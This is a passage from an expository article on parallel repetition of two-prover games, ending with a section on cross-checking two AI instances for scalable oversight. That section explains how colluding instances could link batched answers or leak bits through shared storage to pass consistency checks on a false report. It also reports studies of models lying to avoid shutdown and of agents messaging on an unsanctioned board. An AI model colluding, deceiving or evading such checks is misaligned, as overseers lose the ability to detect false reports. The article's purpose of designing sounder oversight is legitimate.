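| 1,024 | 35 | about 710 bits | 1/8 | about 1 in 23,600 |
| 65,536 | 1,407 | about 45,000 bits | 1/8 | less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁵ |

Each answer consists of a position and r numbers of log k bits each, so log s = 2(r log k + log r). In all three rows, r is a little less than half of log s / log log s, and the fraction approaches one half as k grows. This is the rate in Feige and Verbitsky's theorem.

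### From any constant to any other

A finer count with the same kind of table shows that no fixed number of copies always brings a value of, say, 0.51 below 0.50. The numbers 3/4 and 1/8 alone don't prove this.

This time, mark a fraction p of all pairs as compatible. Among any a lists for Alice and b lists for Bob, we expect p × ab compatible pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a relative of Chernoff's, bounds the chance that the true number exceeds this by t or more by exp(−2t²/(ab)). If we take

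t = √(ab(a + b) r ln k),

that chance is at most k^(−2r(a+b)), while there are at most k^(r(a+b)) ways to choose the lists. Adding up over all sizes a and b gives a total far below 1, so some table stays within this margin for every choice of lists.

We can now sort the wins by position again. The main terms p × a_l b_l add up to at most pk², and the margins add up to at most √(2r k³ ln k). Dividing by k² gives

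p ≤ val(G^r) ≤ val(G) ≤ p + √(2r ln k / k).

If r stays fixed and k grows, the last term tends to 0. For example, with p = 1/2 and 100 copies, about 35 million questions per prover are enough to make the value of one copy at most 0.51, while the value of 100 copies is still at least 0.50. So for any two constants between 0 and 1 and any number of copies, some game has a value below the larger constant but a repeated value above the smaller one.

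Two copies of Feige's game have the same value as one copy. Here the value may fall slightly, but the provers can almost preserve it over any number of copies if the questions and answers are long enough.

### How close the two bounds are

For a game with value 3/4, Holenstein's theorem guarantees that some constant multiple of log s copies brings the value below 1/8. The Feige–Verbitsky game shows that on the order of log s / log log s copies are not always enough. Apart from constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of log log s, which grows slowly, from about 9.5 for answers of 710 bits to about 20 for answers of a million bits.

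The constants make a much bigger difference in practice. For the game with k = 1,024, the provers can win 35 copies with probability at least 1/8. Holenstein's bound requires about 570 million copies to guarantee a probability below 1/8.

The questions in this game are independent, so it is a free game, and a better bound applies. Barak, Rao and colleagues (2009), in *Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Free Projection Games*, prove that a free game with value at most 1 − ε, for ε below 1/2, satisfies

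val(G^n) ≤ (1 − ε²/9)^(n/(18 log s + 3)).

This reduces the number to about 3.8 million, but it still grows in proportion to log s. Restricting to free games, where the two questions are independent, cannot remove this dependence on the answer length, because the Feige–Verbitsky game is free.

The proofs depend on answer length because an answer in one copy can carry information about the questions in other copies. In most games it carries little, but in the Feige–Verbitsky game, the two provers' answers in copy 1 together contain the questions in all r copies.

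The factor log log s comes from the number of bits needed to write those questions down. Each copy that the provers link adds one number to each prover's list, and that number takes log k bits. The condition on the table requires k to be at least roughly 3r log k, so log k is about log log s. Closing the gap would take either a game in which linking one more copy adds only a constant number of bits, or a proof that log s / log log s copies are always enough.

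Neither seems to have happened by 2021, when the summary of the field in *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* listed improvements on Holenstein's bound only for certain types of games.

### Games whose value is already small

The gap closes when the value of a single copy is close to 0. This case needed a new upper bound, because the older ones improve little when the starting value is small. Since 1 − (1 − v)³/6000 is never below 1 − 1/6000, lowering the value of a game from 1/2 to one in a million reduces the number of copies Holenstein's bound requires only about eightfold. In sequential repetition, the same change reduces the number of copies about 20-fold.

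Braverman and Garg write β for the value of one copy and prove that, if β is small enough and n is large enough,

val(G^n) ≤ β^(Ω(n log(1/β) / log s)).

It therefore takes on the order of log s / log(1/β) parallel copies to gain one factor of β, which a single sequential copy would gain. If β is 2^(−100) and the answers have 1,000 bits, this ratio is 10. (The constant in their proof is 4 million, which they make no attempt to reduce.)

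They assume that β is at least 1/s. This holds whenever every question pair has some winning answers, because provers who answer at random then win with probability at least 1/s. If some question pairs are unwinnable, the chance of avoiding them in every copy is the product of the chances for each copy, as in Fortnow's game, and this case can be treated separately.

The ratio log s / log(1/β) comes from a trade-off in the proof. Suppose the provers can win all n copies with probability w. To win a single copy, they put their real questions in one coordinate, as in the earlier proofs, and jointly generate the answers in about T of the others. The choice of T has two effects:

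- Winning all n copies is an event with probability w, so conditioning on it changes the answers by at most about log(1/w) bits. The real coordinate is hidden among T others, and its share of this change is about log(1/w)/T bits.
- The T answer pairs contain up to T log s bits, some of which may depend on the real questions. The real coordinate's share of this is about (T log s)/n bits.

A mismatch of d bits reduces the provers' chance of success by a factor of about 2^(−O(d)). They only have to beat β, so they can tolerate a mismatch of up to about log(1/β) bits. The second effect then allows T to be about n log(1/β) / log s. With this T, if w were above β^T, up to constants in the exponent, the first effect would be small enough for the provers to win the single copy with probability above β, which is impossible. So w is at most about β^T.

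The provers' two distributions may now be far apart, which requires a different form of correlated sampling. Braverman and Garg have each prover multiply all its probabilities by the same large factor before comparing them with the thresholds on the shared list. If each prover's distribution is within log(1/η) bits of the right one in relative entropy, the provers choose the same value with probability at least η¹⁰, and when they do, that value has nearly the right distribution. This probability is too small for a game with value 3/4, where the provers must do better than 3/4, but it is enough when they only need to beat a tiny β.

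To show that their bound is tight, Braverman and Garg use the Feige–Verbitsky game with different parameters. They set r = k^(1/3) and mark each pair of lists as compatible with probability k^(−1/5). For large k, some table has at least a fraction 1/(2k^(1/5)) of its pairs compatible, while no block has more than a fraction k^(−1/10) of its pairs compatible. By the same argument as before, the game's value is at most √(k^(−1/10)) = k^(−1/20). The provers still win r copies with probability at least 1/(2k^(1/5)) by sending their true lists.

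For k = 2⁶⁰, for example, the value of one copy is at most 1/8, yet the provers can win 1,048,576 parallel copies with probability at least 1/8,192. If the copies were played sequentially, five would be enough to bring the provers' chance below 1/8,192.

In this family, log(1/β) is proportional to log k and log s is proportional to r log k, so log s / log(1/β) is proportional to r, the number of copies the provers can link with little loss in winning probability. This matches the upper bound up to constant factors in the exponent.

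Linking a copy always adds log k bits to each answer, but how much it helps the provers depends on the value of the game. When the value is 3/4, winning a copy separately would lower their chance by only a constant factor, so linking adds log k bits to avoid a loss of less than one bit of probability. When the value is a power of 1/k, winning a copy separately would lose them about as many bits of probability as linking adds to the answer, so the extra factor disappears.

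### What can replace the answer length

Long answers don't always help the provers. If the verifier let the suspects in the dinner game add a page of irrelevant text to each answer, log s would be much larger but the value of n copies would stay the same. A good bound should not depend on such text.

Parnafes, Raz and Wigderson showed in 1997, according to Holenstein, that log s can be replaced by a smaller quantity, the logarithm of the partition number. Each question pair has a table with a row for each of Alice's answers and a column for each of Bob's, containing 1 where the verifier accepts and 0 elsewhere. A rectangle consists of the cells where a set of rows meets a set of columns. The partition number is the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangles that together cover all the 1s and none of the 0s. The bound uses the largest partition number over all question pairs.

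In the dinner game, when the interrogator asks about the same guest, the 1s are at (red, red) and (white, white), which takes two rectangles. Questions about different guests also take two. The logarithm of this number is therefore 1, while log s is 2. Adding irrelevant text to the answers makes the rectangles larger but doesn't increase their number.

The replacement works because the provers who try to beat a single copy don't need to know the exact answers in the copies they have supposedly won. They only need to fix enough about those answers that Alice's remaining questions tell her nothing more about Bob's. Knowing which rectangle the answers fall in is enough, because the rectangle puts separate conditions on Alice's answer and Bob's and so creates no new link between them. It also guarantees a win in those copies.

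In Feige's game, given questions x and y, the provers win only if both say "Alice, x" or both say "Bob, y". The partition number is therefore 2, and the logarithm in the bound is 1 instead of 4. This cuts the number of copies that Holenstein's bound requires to bring the value down to 1/4 by a factor of four, from 266,166 to 66,542. The new number stays the same if we describe the game with three answers per prover, whereas the earlier bound changed with the description.

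Holenstein proves a version with a quantity that is never larger than the partition number and may be smaller. Instead of rectangles, it uses α pairs of functions f and g with values between 0 and 1, and requires that

V(x, y, a, b) = f(a, 1)g(b, 1) + … + f(a, α)g(b, α)

for all answers a and b. Each rectangle gives one such pair, with f equal to 1 on its rows, g equal to 1 on its columns, and both 0 elsewhere. The bound on val(G^n) is then the same as before with log α in place of log s.

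If α = 1, the bound no longer depends on the answers at all:

val(G^n) ≤ (1 − (1 − v)²/6000)ⁿ.

When the verifier judges each prover's answer separately, the chances of winning the copies multiply exactly. Suppose each prover receives a fair coin toss and both must guess the other's. They win with probability 1/2 if each answers with their own bit. In n copies, for any question list Alice receives, her guesses can be right for only one of Bob's 2ⁿ lists, so the provers win with probability at most 2^(−n). They achieve this by playing each copy independently with the same strategy.

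The partition number is never larger than the number of answers available to either prover, because each row of the table can be its own rectangle, and so can each column. It can be almost that large. For a fixed question pair and position in the Feige–Verbitsky game, the acceptable answers among the lists with the right numbers at that position form a random table of 0s and 1s, with k^(r−1) rows and as many columns. Such a table almost always has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. Each rectangle, and each pair of functions in Holenstein's version, has rank 1, so it takes at least k^(r−1) of them to build the table. The logarithm of that number is therefore at least (r − 1) log k, which is close to half of log s, so neither refinement improves the bound for this game by much more than a factor of two.

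## Which changes to a game restore the fall in value?

In Feige's game, a second copy does not lower the value at all. The Feige–Verbitsky family fails differently, because the number of copies the verifier needs grows without limit as the answers get longer. This growth cannot happen in projection games, and a verifier can turn any game into a projection game by changing which questions it sends to each player.

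### Projection games

In a projection game, for each pair of questions and each answer from Alice, the verifier accepts at most one answer from Bob. In CHSH, for example, the questions and Alice's bit determine the only bit that wins for Bob. Many proofs that a problem is hard to approximate start from a projection game in which Alice answers several queries, Bob answers one of them, and his answer must agree with hers.

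Rao proved that a projection game of value 1 − ε satisfies

val(G^n) ≤ (1 − ε/2)^(Ω(εn)),

which is (1 − ε²)^(Ω(n)) in the notation of the earlier bounds. The answer length does not appear. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* gives a version with explicit constants. If the value of a projection game is at most v, then

val(G^n) ≤ (2√v / (1 + v))^(n/2).

For v = 3/4, this bound falls below 1/8 at 404 copies, however long the answers are. But in the Feige–Verbitsky game with 65,536 questions per prover, the provers can win 1,407 copies with probability at least 1/8, so this game can't be a projection game. This is also clear from the rules, because each of Alice's lists is compatible with about an eighth of Bob's in the table.

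In the general proofs, the answers that the provers jointly generate for m copies can take up to s^m values. Rao observed that in a projection game the provers can win often only if they keep using a small number of these values.

Suppose we fix the questions in the m copies, and enough of the other questions to make Alice's and Bob's remaining questions independent. Their answers in the m copies are then independent as well. Let γ be the probability that they win all m. Call a combination of Bob's answers rare if he gives it with probability below γ/100. Whatever Alice answers, only one combination of Bob's can win, so the total probability of winning with a rare combination is below γ/100. The other combinations therefore account for more than 99% of the winning probability, and there are at most 100/γ of them. The provers then need to agree on only about log(100/γ) bits, whatever the value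 of s.

In the Feige–Verbitsky game, every combination is rare. The provers send each possible list equally often and still win with probability 1/8, because each list has so many partners.

The rate in Rao's bound can't be improved for projection games in general, because the odd cycle game is a projection game whose value falls no faster than (1 − ε²)^(O(n)). *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* shows that Raz's strategy for the odd cycle game is about as good as any projection game allows, even for a few copies. In any projection game, if n is much smaller than 1/ε², the provers lose at least one of the n copies with probability at least a constant times √n × ε.

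Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel Repetition of k-Player Projection Games*, extended the exponential fall to projection games with more than two provers.

### Is Feige's game a projection game?

Each answer leaves at most one winning reply under the game's definition. If the questions are x and y and Alice says "Alice, x" or "Bob, y", Bob can win only by saying the same. If she names herself with the wrong bit, no reply wins.

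Rao's definition and theorem both allow this. Barak and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every answer of one prover has exactly one winning partner, and Feige's game does not meet it. The Feige–Lovász game meets Rao's definition if the verifier also requires a prover who receives 1 to answer 1. This does not lower the game's value, because the provers' answer to question 1 never affects the result.

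A projection game in the looser sense can therefore have the same value for two copies as for one, but its value must fall once there are enough copies. For Feige's game, the explicit bound above guarantees a value of at most 1/4 after 48 copies, whereas Holenstein's general bound requires 266,166 copies.

### Independent questions

Drawing the two questions independently doesn't prevent the failure at two copies, as Feige's game shows, but it does improve the rate in the long run. Barak and colleagues proved that a free projection game (in their strict sense) of value 1 − ε, with ε below 1/2, satisfies

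val(G^n) ≤ (1 − ε/9)^(n/33 − 1).

The loss per copy is now proportional to ε, as in sequential repetition. For ε = 1/1,000, this bound guarantees a value of at most 1/2 after about 206,000 copies, compared with about 11 million under the explicit bound for all projection games.

With independent questions, Barak and colleagues could use relative entropy throughout. The gain comes from not having to convert it into statistical distance, a step that loses a square root.

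| Kind of game | Bound for n copies of a game of value 1 − ε | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any game | (1 − ε³)^(Ω(n/log s)) | Feige–Lovász game |
| Free game | (1 − ε²)^(Ω(n/log s)) | Feige–Verbitsky game |
| Projection game | (1 − ε²)^(Ω(n)) | odd cycle game |
| Free projection game | (1 − ε)^(Ω(n)) | CHSH |

None of these bounds says anything useful about two copies. The exponent n/33 − 1, for instance, is negative until n reaches 33.

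### The miss-match transformation

Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian found a way to change any two-prover game so that the number of copies needed no longer depends on the answer length. They called the result the miss-match form of the game. One copy works as follows:

1. The verifier draws a question pair (x, y) as in G and sends both questions to Alice.
2. It sends Bob either x, y or a blank, each with probability 1/3. Bob knows which of the three he has received, but Alice does not.
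3. Alice replies with an answer a to x and an answer b to y.
4. Bob answers the question he received. If he received a blank, he has nothing to answer.
5. The verifier accepts if V(x, y, a, b) = 1 and Bob's answer is the same as Alice's answer to that question. If Bob received a blank, only the first condition applies.

In the dinner game, the interrogator would ask one suspect about both guests and the other about one of those guests or about nobody.

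The new game G′, with value v′, is a projection game because Alice's two answers determine the only reply from Bob that can win. If G has value 1, so does G′, since both provers can answer using a strategy that always wins G.

If G has value v below 1, then v′ is at most (v + 2)/3. To see this, let f(x) be Bob's answer when he receives x and g(y) his answer when he receives y. Together, f and g are a strategy for G, so they lose G with probability at least 1 − v. Take any question pair on which they lose. Alice can't answer with f(x) and g(y), because the verifier would reject. So either her answers are unacceptable, or at least one of them differs from Bob's. Bob receives the question on which they differ with probability at least 1/3. The provers therefore lose G′ with probability at least (1 − v)/3, and

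v′ ≤ 1 − (1 − v)/3 = (v + 2)/3.

A game with value 3/4 becomes one with value at most 11/12, and the value of Feige's game goes from 1/2 to at most 5/6. The provers reach 5/6 if Alice gives the true answer "Alice, x" to both questions, while Bob answers "Alice, x" if he receives x and "Alice, 0" if he receives y. They lose only when x = 1 and Bob receives y, which happens with probability 1/6.

The transformation makes a single copy easier to pass, but the provers find it much harder to link their answers across copies.

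### What the blanks do

The blanks alone rule out the failure of Feige's game. Suppose every question pair in G has some winning answers and v is below 1. In two copies of G′, we can assume Alice always gives acceptable answers, since an unacceptable one is certain to lose. The provers then win copy 1 whenever Bob's question there is blank.

To keep the value unchanged, they would also have to win copy 2 in all of those cases. But a blank tells Bob nothing, so they are playing copy 2 as if it were the only copy, and they lose it with probability at least 1 − v′. They therefore win copy 1 and lose copy 2 with probability at least (1 − v′)/3. Since they win copy 1 with probability at most v′,

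val(G′²) ≤ v′ − (1 − v′)/3.

For Feige's game, this gives 7/9, compared with 5/6 for one copy. The same argument, applied when Bob's first n questions are all blank, shows that each added copy lowers the value, but by an amount that shrinks quickly with n.

The larger effect comes from Alice having to predict Bob's answers, even though she sees every question in the transformed game. If his answer in copy 1 depends on his question in copy 2, she has to allow for three possible questions there and can match only one of his possible answers.

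Feige's strategy shows what is lost. Suppose Alice answers "Alice, x₁" to both questions in copy 1 and "Bob, y₂" to both in copy 2. Bob has to repeat these wherever his question isn't blank. He knows x₁ if he received it, and otherwise he has to guess. The same goes for y₂. In the nine equally likely combinations of what he receives, he is certain to win in four, wins with probability 1/2 in four and wins with probability 1/4 in one. The total is 25/36, which is exactly (5/6)², so linking the copies in this way now gains nothing. (Some other strategy may still do slightly better than 25/36. The bound above leaves room up to 28/36.)

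The provers' strategy in the Feige–Verbitsky game, which is to send whole lists of questions, also stops working. In 35 copies of that game with 1,024 questions per prover, Bob now has to repeat Alice's answer wherever he receives a question, and that answer contains a full list of 35 numbers. He has only about a third of them, so he would have to guess about 23 numbers between 1 and 1,024.

### How many copies are then enough?

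Feige and Kilian proved that the number of transformed copies needed to reduce the error from one constant to another depends only on those two constants. Moshkovitz (2014), in *Parallel Repetition From Fortification*, describes their bound as polynomial, with the value falling to δ when the number of copies is a large enough polynomial in 1/δ and 1/(1 − v).

She also explains the intuition using a variant in which the verifier sends both provers the same kind of question. In some copies, it sends two related questions and compares the answers, which forces the provers to answer consistently. In the others, it sends unrelated questions to confuse them. The provers can't tell these copies apart, so they have to be consistent almost everywhere.

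Because G′ is a projection game, the later bounds for projection games also apply to it. If G has value at most 3/4, then G′ has value at most 11/12, and repeating G′ about 4,400 times brings the value of the repeated game below 1/8, whatever the answer length. But in the untransformed Feige–Verbitsky game with 262,144 questions per prover, the provers can win 5,006 copies with probability at least 1/8, and with more questions they can win more copies with that probability.

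Rao's theorem removes the need for blanks. In the version he describes, one prover answers all the verifier's queries and the other answers one of them, chosen at random. With two queries, the same argument as before gives a value of at most (v + 1)/2. A game of value 3/4 therefore becomes one of value at most 7/8, and about 1,870 copies are enough to bring the value below 1/8.

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson (2009), in *New Direct-Product Testers and 2-Query PCPs*, gave a simpler analysis of what they describe as essentially the miss-match system. Their verifier requires the two provers' answers to agree in about √n of the n copies, and hides which ones. They proved that the error falls like exp(−ε√n), up to a constant in the exponent, whereas Feige and Kilian had proved only a polynomial fall. Rao's bound, roughly exp(−ε²n), is stronger for large n, but its proof is harder.

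The transformation helps when a game's answers are long enough to carry many questions from other copies. The answers in Feige's game are two bits long, so there is little for the transformation to remove, and it still raises the value of a single copy. Four ordinary copies of Feige's game bring the value down to 1/4, but the transformed game needs at least eight, because independent play wins seven copies with probability (5/6)⁷, about 0.28.

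### Fortification

Moshkovitz's own transformation, fortification, aims for a stronger result, in which the value of two copies is close to the square of the value of one. A win in copy 1 can restrict the questions in copy 2 to a part of the game that is easy to win. In Feige's strategy, a win in copy 1 means that y₂ = x₁, and if Bob's question is always the same known bit, the provers can win every time by naming Bob. A game is fortified if its value hardly rises when we restrict each prover to any subset of their questions that is not too small.

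To fortify a projection game, the verifier hides each real question in a bundle of related ones. Each prover answers the whole bundle, and the verifier checks only the answers to the real questions. The value of a single copy stays the same. The verifier chooses the bundles so that any large set of them covers the original questions almost evenly, which means that learning which large set a bundle belongs to says little about the real question. Moshkovitz proved that if the game is sufficiently fortified,

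val(G²) ≤ val(G) × (val(G) + ε) + ε.

With val(G) = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.265, close to the ideal 0.25.

Fortifying a game lengthens the answers by a factor polynomial in 1/δ, where δ is the size of the smallest subset the verifier guards against. This size must be smaller when Bob has more possible answers. The verifier can reach any constant error by repeatedly fortifying and squaring the game.

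Bhangale, Saptharishi and colleagues (2015) showed in *On Fortification of Projection Games* that the graphs Moshkovitz used to choose the bundles in the first published construction were not sufficient, and replaced them with graphs that satisfy a stronger condition. Moshkovitz corrected the proof in a revised version the same year. *Parallel repetition via fortification* later showed that the method works for every two-prover game, not only projection games.

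## Does this failure matter when two AI systems are cross-checked on many questions at once?

The failure matters if both systems see the whole batch before they answer and the checker treats a perfect score as strong evidence. No published experiment seems to have tested whether current models exploit the failure, though several show that models have some of the abilities needed.

The setting comes from scalable oversight, the problem of checking the work of an AI system that is more capable than its checker. One proposal is to question two systems separately. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) defines a protocol in which a weaker verifier cross-examines two AI provers under the rules of a two-prover game.

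### The cross-check as a game

Suppose a model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports that the company broke no laws. The checker can't read all the records, so it asks two separate instances of the model linked questions. It might ask one instance who approved a certain payment and the other who was on leave that week.

The two instances are Alice and Bob, the checker is the verifier, and its definition of a contradiction is the rule V. If the checker sends 20 linked pairs at once and accepts the report only if it finds no contradiction, the instances are playing G^20. If the report is false, v is the highest probability that any strategy passes the check on one pair.

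This failure matters only if the checker compares the two systems' answers with each other. If it can judge each answer separately, for example against an answer key, the chances of passing each question multiply exactly.

### Twenty pairs

Suppose v is 1/2, so instances defending a false report pass one pair half the time. The naive estimate for 20 pairs is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. If the check behaves like Feige's game, where two linked copies are as easy to win as one, the instances can link the 20 pairs two by two and pass with probability 1/2¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

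How much a batch proves depends on the structure of the check:

| What the checker knows, if v is about 1/2 | Chance of passing 20 pairs | Pairs needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer depends only on its own question | at most 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 |
| The check behaves like Feige's game | at most 1 in 1,024 | 40 |
| One instance's answer leaves the other at most one acceptable answer | at most 1/2 | 470 are enough |
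| Nothing about the structure | can be about 1/2 | no fixed number is always enough |

The third row uses the explicit bound for projection games, which says nothing useful about only 20 pairs.

The last row comes from the Feige–Verbitsky game, where each prover answers with its whole list of questions. With about 6.3 million possible questions per instance, some version of the game has a pass probability of at most 0.51 for one question pair but at least 0.50 for all 20 pairs together. The answers would be only about 57 bytes long.

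Language models usually answer in free text, so answer length doesn't prevent this strategy unless the checker reads only a yes or no from each answer.

### Would real models find a linked strategy?

The theorems concern the best possible strategy, and two instances of a model may play much worse. To use Feige's strategy, they would have to recognise the structure of the check, choose the same way of linking the pairs, and settle which of them takes which role, all without communicating.

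Shared weights make it easier for two instances to coordinate, because whatever one would work out from the instructions, the other is likely to work out too. The theory still applies, since this amounts to a strategy agreed in advance, which the definition of v already allows.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of such agreement in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions in which players succeed by choosing the same option without communicating. The models often matched or beat human players, and models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups did. More reasoning did not help. In some cases a model reasoned at length and then picked the first option on a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Choosing a matching option is much simpler than applying a matching rule to two different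 lists of questions, so these results show only part of the ability that linking requires.

Training might also produce linked answers even if no model reasons about games. Suppose developers reward two instances only when they pass a whole batch. In 20 copies of Feige's game, instances that link the copies in pairs earn the reward 1,024 times as often as instances that play each copy separately. Linking earns nothing extra if the reward is the average score. Whether training would find such a strategy in practice is an open question.

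The value v is also uncertain for a real cross-check, whereas in the games of earlier sections it follows from the rules. A developer can plant false claims and measure how often the instances pass one pair of questions, but this gives only a lower bound on v, since a better strategy may exist. If the measured rate is 50% and the true value is 0.9, instances that use the best strategy on each pair separately pass all 20 of 20 pairs about 12% of the time.

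The game's value can even be 1. If a false account of the records fits every question the checker might ask, both instances can give that account and never contradict each other.

Two copies of a model may also agree on a falsehood because they make the same mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeats an error. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Using two different models therefore makes accidental agreement on a falsehood less likely, but it does not lower v, which covers every strategy the two could have agreed on.

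### Do models answer batched questions jointly?

A linked strategy requires the answer to one question to depend on the other questions in the batch. Language models that read a batch in one prompt show this kind of dependence, though not as a way to pass a cross-check.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters 2,000 items for each of three judgement tasks, first in random batches of 25 and then in new random batches. When the task was to judge whether a comment was harmful or to grade a short answer, the new batch changed 11–22% of the decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. For four larger models, the new batch changed 6–15%. On the easier task of giving reviews star ratings, it changed only 3–4%.

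One model graded a student's answer as correct when it saw the answer alone and in one random batch, but as partially correct in two other random batches. It gave each verdict with high confidence.

Xie and Alanwar also edited the batches to see where the influence came from. Replacing only the text of the neighbouring items changed 9–26% of the decisions, and replacing only the model's earlier verdicts changed 7–23%. So each answer can depend on the other questions and on the answers the model has already written.

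Whether this happens depends on how a system processes a request. In the batch tests of *JevBench* (2026), nineteen models that handle each question separately gave answers that did not depend on the rest of the batch. Two other designs, which read the questions together, failed the tests. Reversing the order left one design's answers unchanged in only 13% of tests.

Some developers want this dependence. *SCBO* (2026) uses a model to predict how people would answer surveys, and batches the questions so that later answers can build on earlier ones.

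None of this makes two instances win together. Accidental dependence could even hurt them, because their batches contain different questions and their answers may drift in different directions. It can also make honest systems appear to contradict each other. Suppose a checker asks two honest instances about the same 20 ambiguous items in different batches and treats any difference as a contradiction. Xie and Alanwar found an average rate of change of 14.8% for the five smaller models. At that rate, the instances would agree on all 20 items only about 4% of the time if the changes were independent, so the checker would reject nearly every honest pair.

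### What existing consistency checks test

The experiment in *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a cross-check between separated instances. The researchers had a model secretly choose an object from a short list and answer a few yes-or-no questions about it. They then copied the whole conversation several times, picked a different candidate for each copy, and asked whether it was the chosen object. An honest model says yes in exactly one copy. They counted it as deception if every copy said no.

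None of the three models denied every object when it had no incentive to lie. When the instructions said that the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in about 27%, while GPT-4o never did. All three models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment shows that separate copies of a model can contradict each other when a lie helps each copy individually, and that a checker can catch the contradictions.

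Each copy received only one question, so the models could not link their answers across a batch. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a model that asks follow-up questions and compares the answers with the target model's own explanation, but it does not check for links between answers either.

A direct test would give two separated instances one pair of linked questions, then many pairs at once, and compare how often they pass the whole batch with the rate expected from their single-pair results. The experiments above don't include this comparison.

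### What if the instances can communicate?

A communication channel between the two systems breaks the game's rule that players cannot communicate after receiving their questions, but shared weights do not. In 20 copies of Feige's game, Alice could send Bob her 20 question bits in three characters of text, and both could then win every copy by naming Alice and giving her bit.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

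Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* that a verifier can't check whether two provers are independent or whether a prover has no memory. They conclude that such protocols can provide safety but are unsuitable when security is needed. Someone other than the verifier therefore has to keep the provers separate.

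If some information leaks anyway, the check can survive as long as the amount is small. Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*, prove this with a guessing argument. Suppose two provers exchange ℓ bits and win G^n with probability p. They could do without the messages as follows:

1. Before the game, they use shared randomness to guess all ℓ bits.
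2. Each prover checks whether the guess agrees with the bits that it would have sent, and gives up if not.
3. If neither gives up, they answer as though they had really exchanged those bits.

The guess is right with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the provers win without communicating with probability at least 2^(−ℓ) × p. This can't exceed val(G^n), and therefore

p ≤ 2^ℓ × val(G^n).

Each leaked bit at most doubles the chance of passing. For 20 copies of Feige's game, a 5-bit leak raises the upper bound on that chance from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32, and a 10-bit leak raises it to 1, so it no longer rules anything out. With ℓ leaked bits, 40 + 2ℓ copies are enough to keep the chance below one in a million. That means 240 copies are enough for a 100-bit leak, and 16,040 for a 1,000-character message at 8 bits per character.

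Asadi and colleagues show that the chance of passing n copies still falls exponentially in n if the number of bits the provers leak to each other is at most a small enough constant times n. This holds when the value of one copy is a constant below 1 and the answers have constant length. The checker must know a limit on the leak in advance. If the provers can exchange as many bits as their questions contain, they are effectively one prover.

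Asadi and colleagues also consider one-way leaks, which could happen if the first instance leaves a note that the second reads later. Their protocol asks the first instance for answers to all k items of a randomly chosen constraint, then asks the second about one of those items at random. A note of ℓ bits lets the second instance choose among 2^ℓ prepared sets of answers. Suppose the claim is false and any one set satisfies at most a fraction 1/2^(ℓ+1) of the constraints. At most half of the constraints are then satisfied by even one of the sets, so with probability at least 1/2 the checker picks a constraint that none of them satisfies. To satisfy that constraint, the first instance must give answers that differ from the second's on at least one of the k items. The checker asks about such an item with probability at least 1/k, so it detects the false claim with probability at least 1/(2k).

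### A fresh context for every question

The most direct remedy is to show each instance only one question. This is the scheme that uses a new pair of provers for every copy of the game, so the chance of passing all 20 pairs is at most v²⁰. Replacing the provers each time is awkward when they are people or bank cards, but a developer can copy a model as often as needed.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for a single prover. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state and restores it before each question. The model keeps everything it read and claimed before the snapshot but has no record of the other questions, so it can't adapt one answer to another.

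This works only if the snapshot includes all the memory the model can use. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover can use external storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. For an AI agent, that storage could be a file, a shared cache or a log that later copies can read. Their experiments measured the running time and number of queries of a formal protocol, and did not test whether language models try to link answers or secretly carry information past a rewind.

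Separate contexts cost more because each instance reads the shared material. Xie and Alanwar give a formula for this, in which S is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the shared instructions and L is the number in each question. Many providers store a shared beginning and charge less for reading it again, often a tenth of the normal price. The table applies the formula to batches of 20 questions at that price, ignoring output and the cost of storing the shared text.

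| Billed input tokens per question | Short instructions (S = 2,000, L = 200) | Long records (S = 200,000, L = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts, no stored text | 2,200 | 200,200 |
| Separate contexts, stored text | 400 | 20,200 |
| One batch, no stored text | 300 | 10,200 |
| One batch, stored text | 210 | 1,200 |

Separate contexts cost about twice as much as the cheapest batch with short instructions, and about 17 times as much with hundreds of pages of records. Xie and Alanwar mention an alternative, a mask inside the model that gives each question access only to itself and the shared text. It would give the same separation within one request, but the developer has to build it into the system.

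### Asking in sequence

The checker can also keep the same two instances and ask the question pairs one at a time. The chance of passing all n pairs is again at most vⁿ.

The instances may even talk between rounds, because the new questions are independent of anything they could tell each other. But they must not communicate after they receive a new pair of questions, because in Feige's game sending one bit then is enough to win the round.

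Asking the questions one round at a time takes longer. If an answer takes half a minute, 20 rounds take ten minutes instead of half a minute. Each round also adds computation, since each instance has to process all its earlier questions and answers.

### Reading the average instead of one perfect batch

If the checker has to ask questions in batches, the average score is harder to manipulate than the chance of a perfect score. Linking answers across questions can't raise the expected average above v, the highest expected score on a single question.

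The checker still needs many batches, because linked answers make the score of one batch vary more. Suppose v is 1/2 and the checker sends each batch of 20 pairs to fresh instances, accepting the report if the average score is at least 75%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that dishonest instances reach that average over m batches is at most exp(−m/8). This bound falls below one in a million at 111 batches, or 2,220 pairs. If the instances link only two pairs at a time, as in Feige's game, 11 batches are enough.

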